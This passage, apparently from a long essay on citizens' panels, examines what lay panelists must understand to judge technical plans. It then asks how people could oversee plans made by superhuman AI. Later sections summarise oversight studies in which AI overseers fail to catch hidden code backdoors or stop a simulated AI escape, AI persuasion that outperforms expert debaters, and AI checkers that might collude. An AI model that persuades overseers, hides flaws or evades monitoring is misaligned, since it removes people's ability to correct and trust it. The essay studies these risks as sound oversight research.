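Panelists should write down their figures, so that few can be right by luck. If they will have a fact sheet when they vote, they should also have it during the test, since they need to be able to use the number, not remember it. A second ballot would have been especially useful in the Danish screening poll, where at most 21 percent of panelists knew all four numbers.

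### Why modest knowledge may be enough

People who think panels need little technical knowledge point out that judgements about outcomes depend on values. Experts can supply the facts, much as a surgeon tells a patient how often each operation succeeds. The patient can then choose without knowing how to operate.

Shortcuts may also substitute for detailed knowledge. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed California voters who faced five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. Poorly informed voters who had a suitable shortcut, such as knowing which side the insurance industry was on, voted much like well-informed ones. This is the same comparison as the one between maize panelists who know the cost and those who don't, and here not knowing the details seems to have made little difference. However, if the questions used to identify well-informed voters missed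 the decisive facts, both groups could have been wrong.

Shortcuts also depend on having someone credible to follow. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* uses a mathematical model to show that when voters have incomplete information, the result matches what a majority would want with full information only if voters have enough chances to take cues from other credible participants.

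Panelists may have fewer chances than voters to judge a proposal by which interest groups support it. Most drivers can guess whether their interests match an insurer's. A panelist considering maize may hear from a seed company and an organic growers' association, know exactly what each stands to gain, and share neither group's interests. If organisers choose only neutral experts, panelists don't even have these known interests to guide them.

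### Why it may not be enough

A panelist can't weigh a trade-off without knowing roughly how large each side of it is. Suppose a panelist would accept up to ten overdiagnoses for each death that breast cancer screening prevents. That is her value judgement, and no expert can correct it, but she needs two more numbers to turn it into a vote. If w is the number of harms she would accept for each benefit, B the number of benefits and H the number of harms, she should support the programme when

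w × B > H

Suppose a panelist thinks preventing one death is worth overdiagnosing up to 10 women. If screening prevents two deaths, she should support it if it overdiagnoses 10 women and oppose it if it overdiagnoses 30, although her values are the same in both cases.

Organisers could print the two numbers on a card, which works well when experts agree on them. If the experts disagree, the panelist has to decide whose numbers to use, and the argument then depends on whether lay people can tell which expert to trust.

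In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work with specialists in their own language. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with specialists. Popular accounts give people much less understanding, and a weekend with a booklet and a few speakers probably leaves most panelists at about that level.

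Collins and Evans also point out that everyone has practice in judging other people. A panelist can notice when an expert dodges a question or has a financial stake in the answer, as she would with a salesman. This skill supports the optimistic view only up to a point, because it helps her spot a dishonest expert but not an honest one who relied on pollen measurements from an unusually sheltered valley. To notice that problem, she has to know that wind affects the result and think to ask where the measurements came from.

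Lay people can also have expertise. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who after the Chernobyl accident knew things about grazing on their hills that the government's scientists had missed. A maize farmer on the panel may likewise know the cost of a strip better than the economist does, but the other 14 panelists still have to decide whether to believe him.

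### Do people who know more change their minds more?

Deliberation often changes opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites James Fishkin's evidence from nine national deliberative polls, in which 72 percent of 58 measures of policy opinion changed significantly. It is less clear that knowledge causes the changes.

The best-known evidence that knowledge affects how panelists' opinions change comes from the 1994 Manchester poll on crime. Luskin and colleagues grouped the opinions into five subjects and found that panelists who knew most at the end had moved furthest on four of them: punishment, the police, the rights of suspects and self-protection. The estimates imply that, on a 100-point scale of support for stricter punishment, a panelist who started at their discussion group's average became about 9 points more lenient if they answered all seven knowledge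 items correctly, and about 1 point more lenient if they answered none correctly. Knowledge made no difference on the fifth subject, which covered remedies such as firmer school discipline.

These results are consistent with the idea that learning changes minds, but other explanations are possible. Final scores include what panelists knew before the poll, so people who were already well informed may have been more open to the arguments. Three of the seven items were about general politics and had little to do with crime. The estimates also explain only about 8 percent of the variation in how much people's views on punishment changed.

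Later studies have mostly failed to find the link. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed a three-day poll on immigration and climate change. Panelists' average support for immigration rose from 5.5 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale, while a control group stayed at 5.1. But panelists who gained more on a six-question quiz did not change their views more on either topic. One possible reason is that knowledge strengthens both tolerant and hostile views, so the effects cancel out. That would fit Smets and Isernia's finding that deliberation in the same poll strengthened existing beliefs about immigration.

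Arguments from other panelists may change opinions more than facts do. *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) studied 264 Americans who discussed Iraq, trade and other national issues online in January 2004. Westwood and his coders recorded who addressed whom in 75 hours of discussion, and whether the speaker gave a reason. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion, but reasoned arguments that one panelist addressed directly to another did, and the listener usually moved towards the speaker's side. Each such argument from a more liberal panelist was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and arguments from conservatives had a smaller effect.

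The test in that poll was a poor match for the opinions, since 24 of its 31 questions were about where presidential candidates stood on the issues. But questions tied to each issue gave the same result, so the mismatch may not fully explain it. Westwood suggests that most panelists already had firm views on such familiar subjects, and that knowledge could matter more on obscure ones. That would make the Manchester result easier to reconcile with his and would be encouraging for technology panels. However, the US nanotechnology forum showed no link between knowledge and opinion on a subject that was new to most of its members, perhaps because its questions had little to do with the choices.

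People can learn a good deal without changing their minds, so a convenor should check whether each panelist's vote fits the facts. The second ballot tests this more directly than any correlation.

### Are their opinions more coherent?

Knowledge might also improve a verdict by helping panelists connect their opinions. In *Increasing Political Sophistication Through Public Deliberation*, Gastil and Dillard (1999) surveyed participants in the National Issues Forums, a series of American discussion events, before and after discussions of seven political issues. Afterwards, participants' beliefs were more differentiated and integrated, meaning roughly that they drew more distinctions and connected them better. Participants were also more certain of their attitudes.

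In *A different take on the deliberative poll information, deliberation, and attitude constraint*, Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005) used five British polls from the 1990s to examine whether deliberation increases attitude constraint, the degree to which one person's attitudes are consistent with one another. If it does, a panelist's view on sentencing should become a better guide to their view on building prisons. They doubted that deliberation reliably has this effect.

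Consistent opinions can still rest on an error, such as the belief that a single grain of Bt pollen poisons an organic crop. Inconsistent opinions are more useful to a convenor because they show where to ask a question. If a panelist accepts that the strip is cheap, believes that it works, wants to protect organic growers and still votes against it, either she has a reason she hasn't mentioned or she has lost track of the argument.

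### What a majority can and can't correct

A panel may be more reliable than its members if their mistakes cancel out. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this happens. His argument covers questions with a right answer, such as whether a strip would keep contamination below the buyers' limit. It does not cover whether organic growers deserve protection. Assume that each of 15 panelists has the same probability p of being right, and that they judge independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least eight panelists are, and the probability of that is

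P = Σ C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), summed from k = 8 to k = 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from 15. If p is 0.6, the chance that exactly eight are right is 6,435 × 0.6^8 × 0.4^7, or about 18 percent. Adding the chances for nine, ten and so on up to 15 gives 79 percent. If p is 0.4, the same sum gives only 21 percent. Larger panels widen the gap:

| Panelists | Majority right if p = 0.6 (%) | Majority right if p = 0.4 (%) |
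|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 15 | 79 | 21 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 |

A common misconception can easily push p below one half. Suppose two-thirds of the public think pollen falls to the ground within a few metres. People who believe this reach the right verdict on the strip one time in five, and everyone else does so four times in five. A randomly chosen panelist is then right with probability (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.8), which is 0.4. A panel of 15 will probably get the answer wrong, and a panel of 101 almost certainly will, because the share of wrong verdicts in a larger panel is likely to be closer to 60%. The organisers would do far better to correct the misconception than to recruit more people.

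Deliberation also makes panelists' judgments less independent, since they read the same booklet, question the same experts and listen to one another. Suppose the briefing is sound three times in four, and each panelist is then right with probability 0.7. The rest of the time it contains a serious mistake, and the probability falls to 0.3. The average panelist is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority of a 15-person panel is right only about 72 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if their judgments were independent. Adding panelists can't raise the figure above 75 percent, because it doesn't correct a bad briefing.

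Panelists do not simply copy others in their group. Luskin and colleagues estimate that in Manchester, moving someone from the discussion group with the lowest initial average to the one with the highest would have shifted that person's opinion by only about 4 percent of the scale. *Deliberative distortions homogenization polarization and domination in small group discussions* examined 21 deliberative polls and found only a slight tendency for opinions within a group to become more alike.

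There is some evidence of influence, however. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups in the United States. The more support a group's members voiced for a proposal, the further the group moved towards it. The link also held, though less strongly, for members who had said nothing on the topic. It was stronger in groups that gave better reasons but not in groups that raised more new points, which fits Westwood's finding about reasoned arguments. The arguments were not assigned at random, so the groups may already have been leaning towards the proposals their members supported.

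These studies measured opinions, but Condorcet's calculation depends on whether panelists make the same errors. Fifteen panelists can disagree about the strip as sharply as they did on the first morning and still share the same mistaken idea of its cost.

Discussion may still be worthwhile even if it makes panelists' judgements less independent. If it raised each panelist's chance of being right to 0.8 but left them all voting the same way, the panel would be right 80 percent of the time, about as often as a majority of 15 independent people who each had a 0.6 chance. To see whether the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of independence, a convenor can collect private written judgements before and after the discussion, and have an expert check any technical answer that several people changed in the same direction.

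### Four grades of verdict

Panels are often asked for more than their members' knowledge can support. It helps to decide in advance which of four kinds of verdict the organisers need:

| Verdict | Example | What panelists need to understand | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming concerns | Pollen might cost organic growers their buyers | The basic facts and concepts | Experts confirm that the concern is possible |
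| Ranking values | Growers' livelihoods matter more than farmers' freedom to plant up to the boundary | What each choice would mean for the people affected | Each panelist describes what their ranking would give up |
| Choosing among described outcomes | The district should require the strip | The size of each benefit, harm and cost | The decisive-facts test and a second ballot |
| Checking that the outcomes would follow | Fifty metres is enough in a windy district | The causal chain and the quality of conflicting evidence | Written explanations, marked by independent specialists |

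Most panels can probably name concerns, and a single member who thinks of something the experts overlooked may make the panel worthwhile. Ranking values requires little science, but the ranking can depend on how large the risks are. Someone who puts safety above cost usually has a certain amount of danger in mind, and may reverse the order on learning that the danger is a hundred times smaller.

Panelists' lack of numerical knowledge does the most damage when they choose among described outcomes. Organisers can reduce the damage by giving panelists the figures, as the British juries on AI did with accuracy. The verdict then depends on whoever supplied the descriptions. Checking those descriptions is usually a job for specialists, although a panel that asks good questions may expose a weak assumption.

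When a panel doesn't understand enough to give the verdict it was asked for, the organisers can still use a more modest one. The maize panel could replace its unconditional rejection with a conditional recommendation, for example that the district should require the strip if it costs farmers no more than 3 percent of their income. That judgement is the panelists' to make, and the district could apply it whenever someone produced a reliable estimate of the cost.

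## Judging plans that no human expert understands

If the maize panel doubts a figure, its convenor can ask an agronomist. But if an AI system had planned the whole district's farming and no agronomist could fully check the plan, the panelists would still have to say whether they wanted it, and nobody could tell them whether the briefing was right. Some proposals for using advanced AI could put people in this position.

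### What the open agency model asks of people

Drexler offers his open agency model as an alternative to a single AI agent that makes and carries out its own plans. People set a goal and limits, such as a budget and a schedule. Several AI systems then propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people use those assessments to choose one. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

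Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, in which an AI system suggests trips, a person picks one and the system makes the reservations. The traveller knows what a pleasant trip is like and can spot a connection that is too short. But Drexler also has larger tasks in mind, such as developing a drug. For these, people would compare descriptions of what each plan would achieve, along with the critics' comments. They would have to decide which result they preferred and whether to believe the descriptions.

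Drexler says that "arbitrarily-capable" models could fill any of the roles. The plans would be explicit descriptions because other systems have to act on them, and he says that people may be able to read them too, "with caveats". He considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them could still let through a wrong plan that has a clear explanation, or discard the best plan because it lacks one.

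*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher davidad, outlines a related design. He now says his later programme, Safeguarded AI, has made that design largely outdated, though he still considers the programme an open agency architecture.

### The experts behind every panel

The panels described so far all relied on human experts who understood the material. Those experts could check the briefing material, answer panelists' questions and, at Danish consensus conferences, correct errors in the final report.

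Even measuring what panelists understand about a plan requires experts who know the correct answers to the test questions. With a superhuman plan, meaning one that no human expert could have made or can fully check, organisers couldn't write a reliable test on the parts that nobody understood or work out which facts were decisive.

A superhuman plan would have parts that no specialist understands, and people might not know which parts those were. Human experts have gaps in their knowledge too, but Danish doctors know that they can't tell which breast cancers are harmless, and they could tell the panel so. No single engineer understands every part of a nuclear reactor, but each part has specialists who understand it, and they can check one another's work.

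### Long plans and short summaries

The length of a plan might seem to be the main obstacle. Suppose a verdict rests on m claims and a panelist grasps each one with probability q. If grasping one claim makes it no more or less likely that the panelist grasps another, the probability of grasping them all is

q × q × … × q = q^m

The middle column below uses q = 0.9. The last column shows how much the results depend on assuming independence. It describes a panel in which half the members grasp each claim with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.82, so the average is still 0.9. All these numbers are illustrative.

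| Claims the verdict rests on | All grasped, equal panelists (%) | All grasped, mixed panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 69 |
| 10 | 35 | 48 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 18 |

Real panels probably resemble the last column more closely, because someone who follows one technical point is likely to follow others. In the Danish screening poll, multiplying the scores on the four numerical items gives an estimate that about 0.5 percent of panelists knew all four numbers, but the share could have been as high as 21 percent if the same people did well on every item. In both columns, few panelists understand everything in a long plan.

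Suppose a summary condenses the plan into five claims that cover everything the verdict depends on. If a panelist has a 90 percent chance of grasping each claim, independently of the others, the chance of grasping all five is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, whether the full plan contains 50 claims or 50,000. Panels already rely on briefing material for this, as when South Koreans considered two half-built reactors without having to inspect the welds.

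But the summary also has to be faithful, meaning accurate and complete on every point that would change the verdict. If f is the probability that it is, the panelist has a sound basis for judgement with probability

f × q^5

If experts have checked the summary and f is 0.95, the result is 56 percent. It stays there even if the plan grows a hundredfold, as long as experts can still check the summary equally well. If no expert can check it and f falls to 0.5, the result drops to 30 percent, even if the plan stays the same length. Better teaching can't make up for this, because the result can never exceed f. Raising q to 0.99 brings the result to only 48 percent.

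In practice, f depends partly on length, since experts who have to check 50,000 claims will make more mistakes than those who check 50. But they can divide the work, take longer and look at one another's results, so length mostly adds work. If experts don't understand a plan, checking it can be impossible even when the plan is short. "Release this microbe and the river will be clean in ten years" is one sentence, but if no biologist can work out what the microbe will do, no panel can find out whether the sentence is true, and no one would have a good way to estimate f.

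### People judging work above their level

In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, where random guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. These non-specialists were better educated than most panelists, and reading alone helped them only a little.

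A debate between AI systems can help more. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for different answers to questions about a story the human judges could not see. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text the debaters had, but the results were mixed when both had the same information.

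A debater can supply evidence to a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting from it, because the judge can understand the quoted sentences. A judge who has a complete superhuman plan but can't follow it already has the evidence and doesn't understand it. The 88 percent result therefore shows more about judges who lack information than about judges who lack understanding.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of differing ability play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They measured general ability with scores from a public site that compares chatbots. A 400-point gap in these scores means the stronger model is expected to win about 10 out of 11 comparisons.

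| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5 |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two AI models argue | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 |

The success rate for debate is barely above 50%. The estimates assume the most favourable use of intermediate overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. In most of the games, the success rate falls further as the capability gap widens.

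More encouragingly, some results suggest that a well-designed procedure can limit how much a planner gains from being cleverer than its judges. In the main debate experiment, stronger debaters were no harder to judge, and more capable judges did better. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because the flaws were better hidden.

The players were all AI models, and the dishonest ones were instructed to be dishonest. The estimates also extrapolate from fairly simple games, so they can't be converted into a success rate for a citizens' jury. They do suggest that an overseer who copes with a small gap may not cope with a large one.

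### A briefing written by the planner

If the AI system that made the plan also writes the briefing and answers questions, the panel is exposed to its persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again.

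The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further still. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the different groups of human persuaders. A shift of that size could easily reverse a panel's vote. AI's advantage was also greater among participants who knew less about the issue, and everyone would know little about a superhuman plan.

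The amount of information seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and reply speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model.

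But the number of factual claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, even though the AI still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the published figures imply only four or five for the debaters.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Organisers therefore couldn't rely on panelists to say whether a planner's briefing had misled them, or treat high ratings for how much they had learned as evidence that the briefing was accurate.

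These were short private conversations with nobody arguing the other side, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. Panelists have much more time to think, and they hear opposing views and talk to one another. An AI planner might have instructions only to inform, but it could still become persuasive if developers had trained it to get its plans accepted.

Organisers could limit the length and speed of the planner's answers and give a critic equal space. This would reduce the planner's persuasive advantage but wouldn't show which of its claims were true. They could also hold a second vote some months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a panel's majority for a plan faded in the same way, persuasion might have produced much of it, though panelists would also have forgotten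 some of the facts by then.

### Mathematics that outruns its checkers

AI already produces output faster than experts can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They concerned 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

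OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are about 2 percent of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because mathematicians had not examined all the rest.

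In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results in the AI mathematics OpenAI published had a computer-checked proof. Nobody appears to have published how many of the other results independent mathematicians have verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

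Both the quantity of material and the way it is written make it hard to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Quality varies, however, and another mathematician told reporters that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

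ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work. The manuscripts are not yet a clear case of output beyond human understanding, since specialists may eventually follow most of them. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can sometimes determine which, while no computer can do the same for a plan to reorganise farming.

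### What a proof checker settles

The checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Readers don't have to follow the steps or trust whoever wrote them.

Panelists still have to find out whether the Lean version matches the original argument in ordinary language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1 while the expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this showed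 nothing about the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change). The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

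A summary of a plan is also a translation, so it would have the same problem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. If so, no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every text, though people could still check individual translations.

A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem answers the question people asked. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and linked the result to a famous prize problem. The committee of physicists handling the proof later released the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the result proves existence only in a weak sense, which the problem's official description specifically excludes. This is one critic's reading.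 More computing can't settle the dispute because it is about what the problem means. According to a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee's assessments of this part of the work mainly compare the Lean theorem with the claims as stated in words.

A plan supported by a formal proof would raise the same questions. If a computer verifies that a dam will hold as long as the water stays below 40 metres, engineers still have to ask whether the model matches the real dam and whether the water might rise higher, and the panel still has to decide whether the valley should have a dam.

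### Independent AI checkers

If human experts can't verify a plan's reasoning, other AI systems might do it for them. The open agency model relies on several different critics, and Drexler argues that making AI systems deliberately diverse "can almost guarantee" that they fail to collude.

Checkers can miss the same flaws without colluding. Suppose three checkers each miss a serious flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only one time in a thousand. But if every checker misses the same 5 percent of flaws, at least 5 percent will get through no matter how many checkers of the same kind are added. Organisers could plant errors to see which ones each checker finds. But they can only plant errors they understand, so passing this test wouldn't show that the checkers can find flaws in the parts of a plan that nobody understands.

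When checkers disagree, people have to decide which one to believe. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about the new manuscripts, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT may have found a mistake, or it may have failed to follow a correct proof by a more capable model. Someone who can't read the proof can't directly tell which. Panelists who rely on credentials instead would have to compare the systems' past records.

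A reader's comment on Drexler's proposal, *the open agency model*, objects instead that the whole system could drift towards results nobody wants even if every component behaves well, as companies made up of good people sometimes do. A checker that examined only the plan would miss this drift.

Checkers are least reliable when a plan would create conditions that have never existed. They would all extrapolate from much the same historical record, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

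### Breaking a plan into parts

Dividing a plan among specialists makes up for people's inability to follow a long argument, because each specialist examines one part and nobody has to keep the whole plan in mind. But they must judge every part correctly, and a longer plan has more parts to misjudge. If checkers judge each of 50 parts correctly with probability 0.99, and their mistakes are independent, they get all 50 right only 61 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, they would need a probability of 0.999 for each part.

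Specialists who examine parts separately can also miss what happens when the parts interact. Planting Bt maize across a whole district may do a great deal to breed resistant caterpillars, even though a single field does little. A plan with fifty parts has 1,225 pairs to check, and some problems involve more than two parts. People know from experience which combinations to worry about with a familiar crop, but they might have no idea where to look in a plan with unprecedented effects.

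Some steps may also be hard to divide. An AI system might choose one protein out of billions for reasons that no biologist can reconstruct. Splitting the plan would usefully isolate that step but would not make it easier to understand.

### Carrying out a plan in stages

When people can't predict what a plan will do, they can carry it out in stages. They try it on a small scale, look at the results and stop if something goes wrong. They don't need to understand why it works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. Drexler's model includes this safeguard because its systems act in small steps under constant monitoring.

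Small trials tend to miss rare harms. If a new method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining any given farm, a trial on 100 farms will ruin none of them 90 percent of the time. Trials can also miss harms that take years to appear or that depend on how widely a method is used. Pest resistance to Bt maize is both slow to appear and dependent on scale, so a trial lasting one season in one district would look like a success.

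People must also be able to stop the plan. A district can plant a different crop next year, but nobody can recall a modified insect that has bred with wild ones. Each stage may make the next harder to refuse, for example if farmers have sold their old machinery.

When a plan has effects that no one has seen before, the organisers may not know what to measure. If a plan altered the soil in a way ecologists had never seen, measurements of acidity, moisture and yields might look normal until the crops failed.

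### Judging only the described outcomes

Another reply is that people needn't understand how a plan works as long as they can judge its results. On this view, panelists only need to give the third of the four grades of verdict, a choice among described outcomes.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues for a similar arrangement when AI agents write software. Reviewers who can't judge every change can still judge the decisions that the changes must satisfy, which are shorter, more stable and far fewer. The paper also argues that people should keep authority over these decisions even if an agent predicts the consequences better, because the decisions trade off costs and obligations that the project's owners answer for. It presents both points as opinion, and they seem reasonable for software, where automated tests can check many changes against written requirements. But few tests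 could show in advance whether a district's farming plan would meet a panel's requirements.

The panel's verdict would therefore still depend on whether the descriptions were faithful. Organisers could test the system that writes them by asking it to predict things people can measure, such as next year's harvest and pesticide use. If 95 out of 100 predictions were right, panelists would have some reason to trust its next prediction about harvests, but much less reason to trust one about something nobody had ever measured.

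Panelists also have to be able to imagine the outcome. Members of the National Citizens' Technology Forum grew more opposed to implants that link one brain to another, but none of them had lived with such an implant. A panelist could understand every word of a description and still have little idea what it would be like to grow up sharing thoughts with a parent. People who had grown up that way might also judge it by values that few panelists hold today.

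A panel could still set conditions in terms it understands. It might accept the implants only if surgeons can remove them safely and if employers can't dismiss people who refuse them. People could check whether both conditions were met, but the conditions would cover only the harms the panelists had thought of.
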